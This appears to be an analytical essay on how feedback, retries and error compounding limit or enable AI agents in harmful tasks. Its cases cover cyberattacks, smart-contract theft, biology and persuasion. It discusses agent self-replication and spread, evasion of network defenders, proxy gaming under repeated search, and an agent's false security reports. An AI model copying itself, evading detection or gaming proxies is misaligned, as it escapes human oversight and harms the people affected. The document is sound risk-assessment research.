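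Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In later AISI tests, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

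Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with one from 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" could therefore be due to chance. But if the true rate is 30%, four attempts give a 76% chance of completing the attack at least once, and if it is 60%, the chance is 97%.

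An attack on a network also tends to provide signals along the way. An agent can see when it has gained control of another machine. If a later step fails, it can continue from that machine unless the failure cut off its access.

AISI's ranges are easier than well-defended networks because the agent starts with network access, faces no active defenders, and loses nothing if it sets off an alert. If each failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of ending the campaign, an agent with a 30% chance of succeeding on each attempt would eventually succeed only 46% of the time.

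OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, hardly needs retries on some tests of this kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on its network attack simulations, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on tests of evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%, and Astra's attacks against fully hardened targets all failed.

Attackers usually get a much clearer signal of whether they got in than of whether they were noticed, because defenders can watch an intruder without reacting. This might make evasion harder to learn, but Irregular's scores don't establish that, because the evasion tests may just be more difficult.

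### A completed transfer of funds

Of the three signals, money arriving in a thief's account is the most direct evidence of harm, because the victim has already lost that money. The thief can also check the balance quickly. The loss may not last, though, because a bank may reverse the transfer or freeze the account before the thief can spend anything.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) points out that attacks on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer funds automatically, often cause immediate and irreversible losses.

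Researchers can measure these thefts without stealing anything by copying the state of a public blockchain and letting an agent attack the copy. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An attack counts as a success if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. This threshold excludes tiny trading profits that don't come from a meaningful attack.

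With up to eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. The models may have learned some of these attacks from published accounts in their training data. On contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded in 19 cases, worth up to $4.6 million.

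A balance shows how much an attack took as well as whether it worked. In simulated attacks on one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, though both count equally in a simple success rate. An agent that can see the balance can also tell when a change to its attack brings in more.

Agents used the signal this way in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They could test their attacks repeatedly on a copy of the blockchain and see the profit. They often went many steps without making any money. Once they found an attack that worked, often after a test with a small amount, their profit rose to its maximum within a few more steps.

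A clear success signal is especially valuable when successes are rare. Xiao and colleagues ran agents on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Testing each contract once with GPT-5 cost $3,476. The agent found two new flaws, about one per 1,400 contracts, worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. A verifier that accepted 1% of the failures would have added about 28 false findings to the two real ones.

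An exploit that earns revenue in simulation still may not earn it in practice. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds exposed by one of the flaws, someone else moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. A real attacker took about $1,000 through the other flaw four days after the agent found it.

Peng and colleagues show that a clear profit signal doesn't guarantee success. They re-examined EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and two partners on which the best agent had exploited 72.2% of a selected set of tasks. For a harder test, they collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model in the study, and gave five agents a copy of the blockchain from just before each attack. The agents could test their work on the copy, and any net profit counted as a success. None of the 110 combinations of agent and incident produced a net profit.

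The best agent detected 65% of the flaws in a separate test, so turning a flaw into a profitable attack was also an obstacle. If all 110 combinations had the same success rate, that rate could still be as high as 2.7% given this result, which might be enough for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts. But the incidents surely differ in difficulty, and some may have been impossible for these agents.

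Later results were much better. On 200 historical attacks, the best agent in Huang and colleagues' study obtained an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 44.9% on attacks from before its training data ended and 38.8% on later ones, so memorised cases can't explain most of its success. These agents used newer models than those in Peng and colleagues' harder test, but they were also told which function contained the flaw. The agents in that test got no hints, so the gap between the studies doesn't reflect progress alone.

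### A copied agent that runs

An agent that copies itself to another machine can get a clear signal that the copy is running by sending it a question and receiving an answer. This takes seconds, and a well-chosen question makes it unlikely that something else produced the reply.

A reply from the copy doesn't show that it is as capable as the first agent, because it might use a weaker model if the new machine is too small for the original one. The first agent would have to give the copy harder tasks to find out. If no reply arrives, the attempt may still have worked, since the copy may be running but unable to send a message.

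The harm from a running copy depends on what the copy does and how long it survives, and the first agent can't learn either from a quick reply. The copy survives only if someone keeps paying for the machine or fails to notice that it is in use. The first agent has to wait a month to learn whether the copy is still running after a month.

Copies can spread only if they make further copies before anyone shuts them down. Suppose each one makes m working copies on average during its lifetime. If m is 0.8, the first copy leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, copies, including itself, and then the line dies out. If m is above one, the number can keep growing, although the first few copies may still disappear by chance. A single successful copy gives almost no information about whether m is 0.8 or 1.2. Replication therefore gives a clear signal that the first copy worked, but only a slow,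 uncertain one that the copies will keep spreading, which is what would make it most dangerous.

### Do attackers get clearer signals than defenders?

An attacker needs only one attack to work and can usually see when it does. A defender who wants every attack to fail can't confirm this by testing, because even a long run of failed attacks is evidence only about attacks like the ones the defender tried.

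However, defenders can use the attacker's signal for a flaw they already know about. They repair the system, repeat the attack and check that it fails. They also have to check that the system still works for ordinary users.

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, tests both exploits and patches on 40 real flaws in 25 software systems. An exploit succeeds if it works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. A patch succeeds if it stops a known attack and the software still passes its other tests.

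| Agent | Exploits that succeeded | Patches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Three custom agents | 40% to 67.5% | 45% to 60% |

The two commercial agents were far better at defence than at exploitation, while the custom agents were about equally good at both. Codex CLI refused 11.2% of the time for safety reasons. These refusals may have lowered its exploit score, but they were much too few to explain the gap of 57.5 percentage points between its defence and exploit scores.

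In 2026, Huang and colleagues found the opposite for smart contracts. The best exploit score was 43.7%. The paper gives the best patch score as 23.4%, although one of its tables lists 24.5% for an older model. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defenders because the patch tests used a different set of 94 cases, and patches earned either full credit or none, while exploits earned partial credit for partial profit.

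Many patches failed because they broke normal use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also let legitimate transactions through. It is easy to write a contract that stops an attack by rejecting every transaction, but such a contract is useless to its owner. A defender who checked only whether the attack failed would have accepted nearly all of these patches.

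These benchmarks give different results on whether attack or defence is easier, but both are consistent with the claim that attackers usually get clearer signals. Both give the defender a known flaw, a working attack to test against and checks for normal use. Real defenders often have none of these when the flaw is new, and may learn of it only after an attacker has used it.

Unlike many attackers, defenders can build a copy of their own system, attack it as often as they like without setting off an alarm, and restore it after each failure. If an agent breaks into the copy, the defender gets the same clear signal of success that an attacker would, early enough to repair the flaw.

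## Which harmful tasks leave success uncertain?

In many harmful tasks, an agent gets weaker evidence of success than an open door or a full account. The result may come late, take money or skill to measure, or have several possible causes. Success may also mean that nobody notices anything, so the agent's only evidence is the lack of a reaction. In all these cases, more attempts add little until the agent finds a way to reduce the uncertainty.

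### Four sources of uncertainty

An agent with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts on average to succeed. If it waits for each result before trying again, that takes 20 minutes when each result takes a minute, but five years when each takes three months. The agent can save time by making 60 attempts at once and waiting three months to see which ones worked. This gives it a 95% chance of at least one success, but it has to make all 60 attempts, while an agent that sees each result immediately and stops at its first success would make only 19 of the 60 on average. The agent also can't use the result of one attempt to improve the next, so if all 60 share a mistake, it finds out only after making them all.

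Expensive checks raise the cost of every attempt. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and each attempt costs $1, a success costs $20 on average when checking is free, but $2,000 when each check costs $99. An agent that skips the check to save money has to choose among its results without knowing which ones succeeded. Checking may also take skill, and someone who can't do a task well often can't judge the result well.

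When an outcome has several possible causes, an agent can see the outcome and still not know whether its attempt caused it. Suppose an agent tries to persuade companies to cancel a certain kind of project. Companies cancel 20% of these projects anyway, and an approach that works raises the rate to 30%. A single cancellation multiplies the odds that the approach works by only 1.5. If the agent tries 60 different approaches once each, it will see about 12 cancellations even if none of the approaches works. To detect the difference reliably, it would need to use one approach on about 290 companies and leave another 290 alone.

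Silence is only weak evidence that an intruder has escaped notice. Suppose an intruder escapes notice 10% of the time, and defenders who notice one react visibly half the time. If the intruder sees no reaction, the chance that nobody noticed rises only from 10% to 18%. Trying again gives the defenders another chance to notice. Even an intruder who has escaped notice so far may still be noticed later. With a 99% chance of staying hidden each day, it has a 74% chance of staying hidden for a month.

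### Biological work

In laboratory work with living cells, results are often delayed, measurements are expensive, and failures have many possible causes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with such work. The study took place in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers commonly use. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could make as many attempts as they liked.

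The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Four participants with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). This difference is weak evidence either way, because at such low completion rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

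Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a small disadvantage. Some results suggested a benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and with fewer attempts.

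Most participants didn't finish within eight weeks, even with unlimited attempts. They had feedback from the laboratory's measuring instruments and from tests, some of which returned results within a day. But the trial didn't vary the feedback, so it can't show whether clearer or faster signals would have helped.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer from a language model. On one task, the models often gave incorrect information. Participants who used them requested their first materials sooner than those without access, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, participants who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

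The trial tested people helped by mid-2025 models, not agents that plan and act on their own, and today's models are much stronger. It also provided the equipment and materials. But success meant only that a sample passed a laboratory test. An attacker would have much poorer evidence about what happens outside the laboratory, and a failure there wouldn't show which part of the plan had gone wrong. This problem may be part of why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed.

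Language models helped novices much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where the tasks were questions and coding problems on a computer. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Physical skill, feedback quality and task difficulty could all help explain why the benefit was much smaller in the laboratory, but neither study separates their effects.

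### Laboratories that measure automatically

A laboratory run by robots can measure thousands of attempts without a skilled person checking each one. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, researchers from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks describe a system that searched for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots ran them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used those results to design the next batch.

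The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World, or about 200 a day. It reduced the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier process and increased the amount of protein per litre by 27%. OpenAI says intuition is a poor guide here because the mixture has many interacting ingredients, and the effect of changing one is often hard to predict. Making many attempts and measuring the results can make up for poor intuition.

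The task was unusually well suited to retrying because the protein was fluorescent, so an instrument could measure how much a mixture had produced from its glow. Most biological results are harder to measure. But *Molecular LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes other systems that use one measurement to choose the next experiment, including some that adjust a chemical reaction based on its measured yield. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that laboratories provide some of the clearest examples of agents acting in the physical world because they already have instruments and established measurements.

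Physical attempts still use up resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that computation alone can verify an idea in mathematics, while biology needs experiments that take time and money. According to OpenAI, the price of ingredients becomes the limiting factor when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command can also damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. A benchmark in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) shows that existing agents fall short of what fully autonomous laboratory work requires.

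Automated measurement therefore weakens the argument that poor feedback protects against biological misuse, but only for steps whose results an instrument can measure. It doesn't show what a product would do outside the laboratory.

### Persuasion

A persuader can see within minutes whether someone donates, but confirming a lasting change of opinion takes months. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured both in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one experiment, people exchanged messages with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked with Claude gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

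A payment like this is all a fraudster wants, and it doesn't matter why the victim paid. A persuader who wants to learn which messages work has a harder problem, because some people would have given anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the effect only because they had a comparison group.

In three other experiments, the researchers measured how far a conversation changed people's views on British policy questions. They surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The effect of talking with an AI system had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect of talking with a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable after about four and a half months.

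An agent that measured opinions right after each conversation would have overestimated its lasting effect almost sevenfold. To find the mistake, it would have needed a control group, a large follow-up survey and many months. Even that wouldn't show whether it had changed public opinion as a whole, since news, rival campaigns and friends also influence people. If the goal is to swing an election, the agent gets one result, with many possible causes, and has to wait years to try again.

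One of the experiments tested whether feedback makes people more persuasive. After their first round of conversations, 43 elite debaters saw how much each conversation had changed the other person's view, and what the AI system would have written in their place. They studied this material for about eight hours and then tried again. Their average effect rose by one percentage point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. Each debater had only about 20 earlier conversations to learn from, and one person's change of opinion is a noisy signal.

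An AI system could learn from far more conversations than a debater could. This is partly why Hackenburg and colleagues haven't released most of their transcripts, which could help someone train a more persuasive model if paired with measured results. Feedback from earlier studies had already helped the AI systems in these experiments, because their instructions told them to use the strategies that had worked best in those studies.

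### Security testing without a flag

Wiz Research and Irregular noticed that agents report more false findings when there is no flag. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counted such findings on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses, with the university's permission, and reported what they found.

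The best agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built themselves and tested in two versions that used different language models. Each version reported 11 weaknesses, of which 82% were valid in one version and 55% in the other. With so few reports, the difference could be due to chance. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS made several, even though it had a separate module that tried to reproduce each weakness before reporting it.

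In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password. The server had rejected the password and sent the agent back to the login page, but its response carried a code that normally means a request succeeded. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed, so a usable signal was available and the agent misread it.

The lack of flags also made it harder to tell when to keep looking. The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that it had missed and professionals had found. It found each one at least once, so it had the necessary technical skill. But with vague hints, it often reported a minor problem on the same machine and moved on. A flag would have shown that the minor problem wasn't the target.

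False findings probably harm a security tester more than an intruder. The tester's client has to investigate every report, while an intruder who wrongly believes a login has worked will usually find out when they try to use it. Despite its false reports, the better version of ARTEMIS ranked above nine of the ten professionals, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that scoring such tests is subjective. The agents used 2025 models, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

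### AI research

AI research isn't harmful in itself, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that humans could lose control over AI systems that design their own successors. Some of this research has a clear measure of success. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up a small AI training program, which must still pass the same correctness checks. The model can change the code, time it and try again as often as it needs to. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

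The value of a research paper is much harder to measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. In the main test, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

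A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the human experts' objections but was too lenient, usually calling a paper a near miss when the experts rejected it outright. The agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of starting again with a better idea. They also gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

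More attempts of this kind would probably have produced more weak papers. The agents had a reasonably good signal that they were failing, but they couldn't use it effectively. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewer would recognise a good paper, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Human judgement is noisy too. When two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that reviewers accept. If reviewers accepted one worthless paper in ten, a developer who submitted 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

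The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems in a repeat of one question. The larger disagreement is about how much these failures matter. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small improvements that researchers can test, and that agents are already good at finding them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that work has measurable goals, the difficulty of judging a paper would do little to slow automated AI research.

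### When a measurable substitute helps

An agent can make an uncertain task easier to retry by measuring a proxy, something related to its real goal. For example, it might measure a person's opinion right after a conversation instead of a year later, or use an AI reviewer's score instead of an expert's.

Proxies can be very useful even when they are often wrong. Suppose the agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts, at $1 per attempt and $99 per check, also has a free proxy that passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures. If it runs the expensive check only on attempts that pass the proxy, a success costs about $219 on average instead of $2,000. The proxy rejects a few real successes, but the expensive check catches every failure that the proxy passes.

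Without a resource-intensive check at the end, the agent depends on how closely the proxy follows the real goal. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its immediate effect on opinions. This number is a convenient target because an agent can count claims instantly. However, the number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, and people rarely noticed which claims were false. Earlier research also found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. An agent that tried to maximise claims might therefore become better at changing opinions for a few minutes but worse at getting people to act.

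Repeated search makes this problem worse because it favours attempts that score well for the wrong reason. Suppose an agent makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Scores and real value both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. One attempt in 1,000, however, exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the top score, although its real value is only average. The last column shows how much better the chosen attempt is than an average one, in standard deviations:

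| Number of attempts | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Real gain from choosing the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

With 100 attempts, the proxy is clearly worth using. With 5,000, the agent almost always picks an attempt that exploits the flaw, and does no better than choosing at random. It can avoid this by occasionally checking the real outcome and correcting the proxy, but then it faces the original delay and cost again.

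Anthropic reports a case in which Claude agents made real progress on a proxy measure but less on the goal behind it. The agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and they were scored on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in practice.

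Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a human researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The human had chosen badly in every case, so this doesn't show that the models have better judgement than people. But the test lets a developer immediately measure something that normally becomes clear only later, and a task that gives poor feedback today may give better feedback once someone builds such a measure.

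### How the tasks compare

In the table, D marks an entry that rests mainly on data and R one that rests mainly on reasoning:

| Task | Delay | Cost of checking | Risk of misreading the result | Can the agent try again after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a flag in a test system | Seconds (R) | Almost none (D) | Low, except for how the agent got it (D) | Yes (D) |
| Find weaknesses in a live network | Minutes to hours (R) | Expert review (D) | 18% and 45% of ARTEMIS's reports were false (D) | Usually, until someone intervenes (R) |
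| Stay unnoticed in a network | No clear end (R) | High (R) | High, because defenders may stay silent (R) | Often not (R) |
| Obtain a small donation | About ten minutes (D) | Almost none (R) | Low for the payment, higher for its cause (R) | Yes, with another person (D) |
| Change opinions for months | Months (D) | Large survey with a control group (D) | High, because most of the early effect fades (D) | Yes, but not in the same election (R) |
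| Complete laboratory work with living cells | Often days or weeks (D) | Instruments and skill (D) | High for novices (R) | Yes, while time and materials last (D) |
| Cause biological harm outside the laboratory | Uncertain (R) | High (R) | High (R) | Often not (R) |
| Speed up AI training code | One run of the program (R) | Almost none (R) | Low if the correctness checks are good (R) | Yes (D) |
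| Write a valuable research paper | Days or longer (D) | Expert review (D) | High, because reviewers often disagree (D) | Yes, but reviewers' time is limited (R) |

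## Does error compounding still limit what dangerous agents can do?

Error compounding seems to put long harmful operations out of reach for AI agents. The argument has three premises:

1. A long operation has many steps, and all of them have to go right.
2. Each step has some chance of going wrong.
3. Nobody repairs a step that has gone wrong.

Long operations should therefore almost always fail. With a 1% error rate at every step, an agent would complete a 1,000-step operation about once in 23,000 attempts.

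### LeCun's formula and Ord's half-life

A well-known version of the argument concerns language models, which write their answers one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, lets e stand for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

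LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, concluded that such models were "doomed" and that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposed a design that would predict the consequences of whole sequences of actions and choose the best sequence. A similar slide from a New York University seminar, which PPC Land quotes, adds the condition that errors are independent.

Only mistakes that the model never corrects count towards e, so the formula gives no reason to expect e to be large. If a model writes a wrong number and corrects it two lines later, the answer can still be right. A model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right would have an e of about 0.007%, even if it also makes many mistakes that it corrects.

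Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions whether its assumptions fit the systems people use. One assumption is that a system never recovers from an error. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which a system can recover, as it might after a proof checker rejects a step. The post reports no results from this comparison.

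Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to agents. METR had tested AI systems on 170 tasks and estimated each system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent that hasn't failed yet would then have the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work, and its time horizon h would be a half-life. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes would be

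S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This could explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work just by carrying on. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of doing Monday's work has only a one-in-four chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-hazard model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in METR's study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The model implies an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes. It also implies that tasks would have to take less than a minute for a 99% success rate.

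Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents in early 2025 were bad at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their hazard rate were constant, they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, although pooling the results of more and less able people could produce the same pattern.

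### When agents repair some of their mistakes

The assumption that nobody repairs a failed step is the easiest to challenge. An agent that notices every failed step and can repeat it finishes the 50-step task in 53 steps on average, including repeats. Without repairs, it would succeed only 7.7% of the time. Real agents fall between these two cases because they overlook some mistakes and can't undo others.

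Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. A share c of the failures are fatal, because the agent either doesn't notice them or can't undo them. After any other failure, it tries the step again. Its chance of getting past one step follows the same formula as the race between succeeding and being stopped, p / (p + (1 − p)c), and its chance of completing n steps is that number to the power n. With p = 95%, the results are:

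| Share of failures that are fatal | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 27% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 97% | 77% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Errors still compound as long as some failures are fatal, but the rate depends on how often fatal failures occur. If the share of failures that are fatal falls from 10% to 1%, the agent can complete a task ten times as long with the same 77% chance of success, even though it fails just as often at each step.

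Agents often overlook their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues annotated agent runs and found that in 38.5% of those with mistakes, the agent never noticed its first one. If that share of failures were fatal and the agent repaired all the others, it would complete the 50-step task 37% of the time.

Retrying also doesn't help if the agent lacks a skill that a step requires, or if the fault lies in its plan or instructions, as in more than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied.

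*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a signal that comes only at the end of a task becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly train and evaluate agents with signals for individual steps. The survey also cites evidence that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information.

### Does the hazard rate fall as a task goes on?

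If agents recover from many of their mistakes, their success rates on long tasks might fall more slowly than a half-life implies. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, to METR's results. It can be written as

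S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The estimates for AI systems were all below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

For an agent with a one-hour time horizon, lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%, but reduces it on six-minute tasks from 93% to 84%. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 35% chance of completing two days' work if κ were 0.6, compared with 25% if κ were 1.

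Ord warns that these curves are unreliable at the extremes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and their estimates of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Zhao showed in November 2026 that such curves can't establish whether the hazard rate falls within a task. Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of four hours. An agent would complete 28% of the four-hour tasks and 13% of the eight-hour tasks, and nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completed would be ones with the longer half-life. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, an agent that completed 28% of the four-hour tasks would complete only 8% of the eight-hour ones. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in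 a footnote in 2025.

Zhao's proof covers the type of curve that METR uses, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can produce exactly this curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore wouldn't show which kind of mixture produced it.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information. With a constant hazard rate, two one-hour runs are as risky as one two-hour run of the same difficulty. If the rate falls during a run, the two short runs are riskier because both include the first hour, when the rate is highest. If it rises, the long run is riskier.

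When Zhao made this comparison with METR's data, no AI system showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older data release, pairs of runs from different batches provided evidence against a constant or falling rate for all five of the strongest systems. In the newer release, they did so for three of the five strongest. But when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured the human time instead of estimating it, there was no such evidence for any of the ten.

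METR's data can't confirm the assumptions behind these results. Zhao assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length. Reading the result as a change within a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If it isn't, the result may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Testing the same tasks at several lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

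The answer affects how far retries can extend an agent's reach. Suppose an agent with a one-hour time horizon starts over after each failure and recognises success at the end. The table shows the longest task that it has an even chance of completing:

| Attempts allowed | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (κ = 0.6) | Agent always or never solves a given task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
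| 10 | 3.9 hours | 9.7 hours | 1 hour |
| 100 | 7.2 hours | 27 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 10.5 hours | 50 hours | 1 hour |

The two middle columns assume that all tasks of the same length are equally difficult. The last column assumes that they differ as much as possible, so retries add nothing. All three are compatible with the same time horizon. Repeated runs in METR's data agree often enough that the figures in the middle columns are probably too high for a real agent.

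Saving progress helps much more than starting over. With a constant hazard rate and a perfect check after every hour of work, the same agent would have a slightly better than even chance of completing a 50-hour task within 100 one-hour attempts. If it started over after each failure, 100 attempts would give it an even chance of completing only a 7.2-hour task.

### Do agents get worse during a run?

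Experiments that track individual steps suggest that error compounding still limits what dangerous agents can do. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models in more than 10,000 runs on four kinds of artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after an error.

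Accuracy can fall during a run even if the hazard rate, the chance of a first mistake at each step given none so far, stays constant. This happens when one wrong balance makes all later balances wrong.

Another of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence because it comes in several lengths. The agent had to follow a chain of links, and could see each link only after inspecting the one before it. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight, and 27% of the time with 16. If the hazard rate were constant, its eight-link result would imply 45% with 16. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 87% with eight links to 13% with 16, whereas a constant hazard rate would give 76%.

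Both results suggest that the hazard rate rises, but the data are noisy. For example, a smaller Qwen model succeeded more often with 16 links (33%) than with four (7%). Most of the nine models are small or old, and following links on command is much simpler than a real operation.

To check whether long inputs caused the decline, Mittal also gave the models a shortened record of their earlier work. Success then fell even faster as tasks got longer, so shortening the record doesn't replace finding and repairing mistakes.

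Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared short and long tasks in 23,392 runs of ten open models, giving partial credit for unfinished work. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, which take a person at least two hours. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a task's length in human time doesn't alone determine how much worse an agent does.

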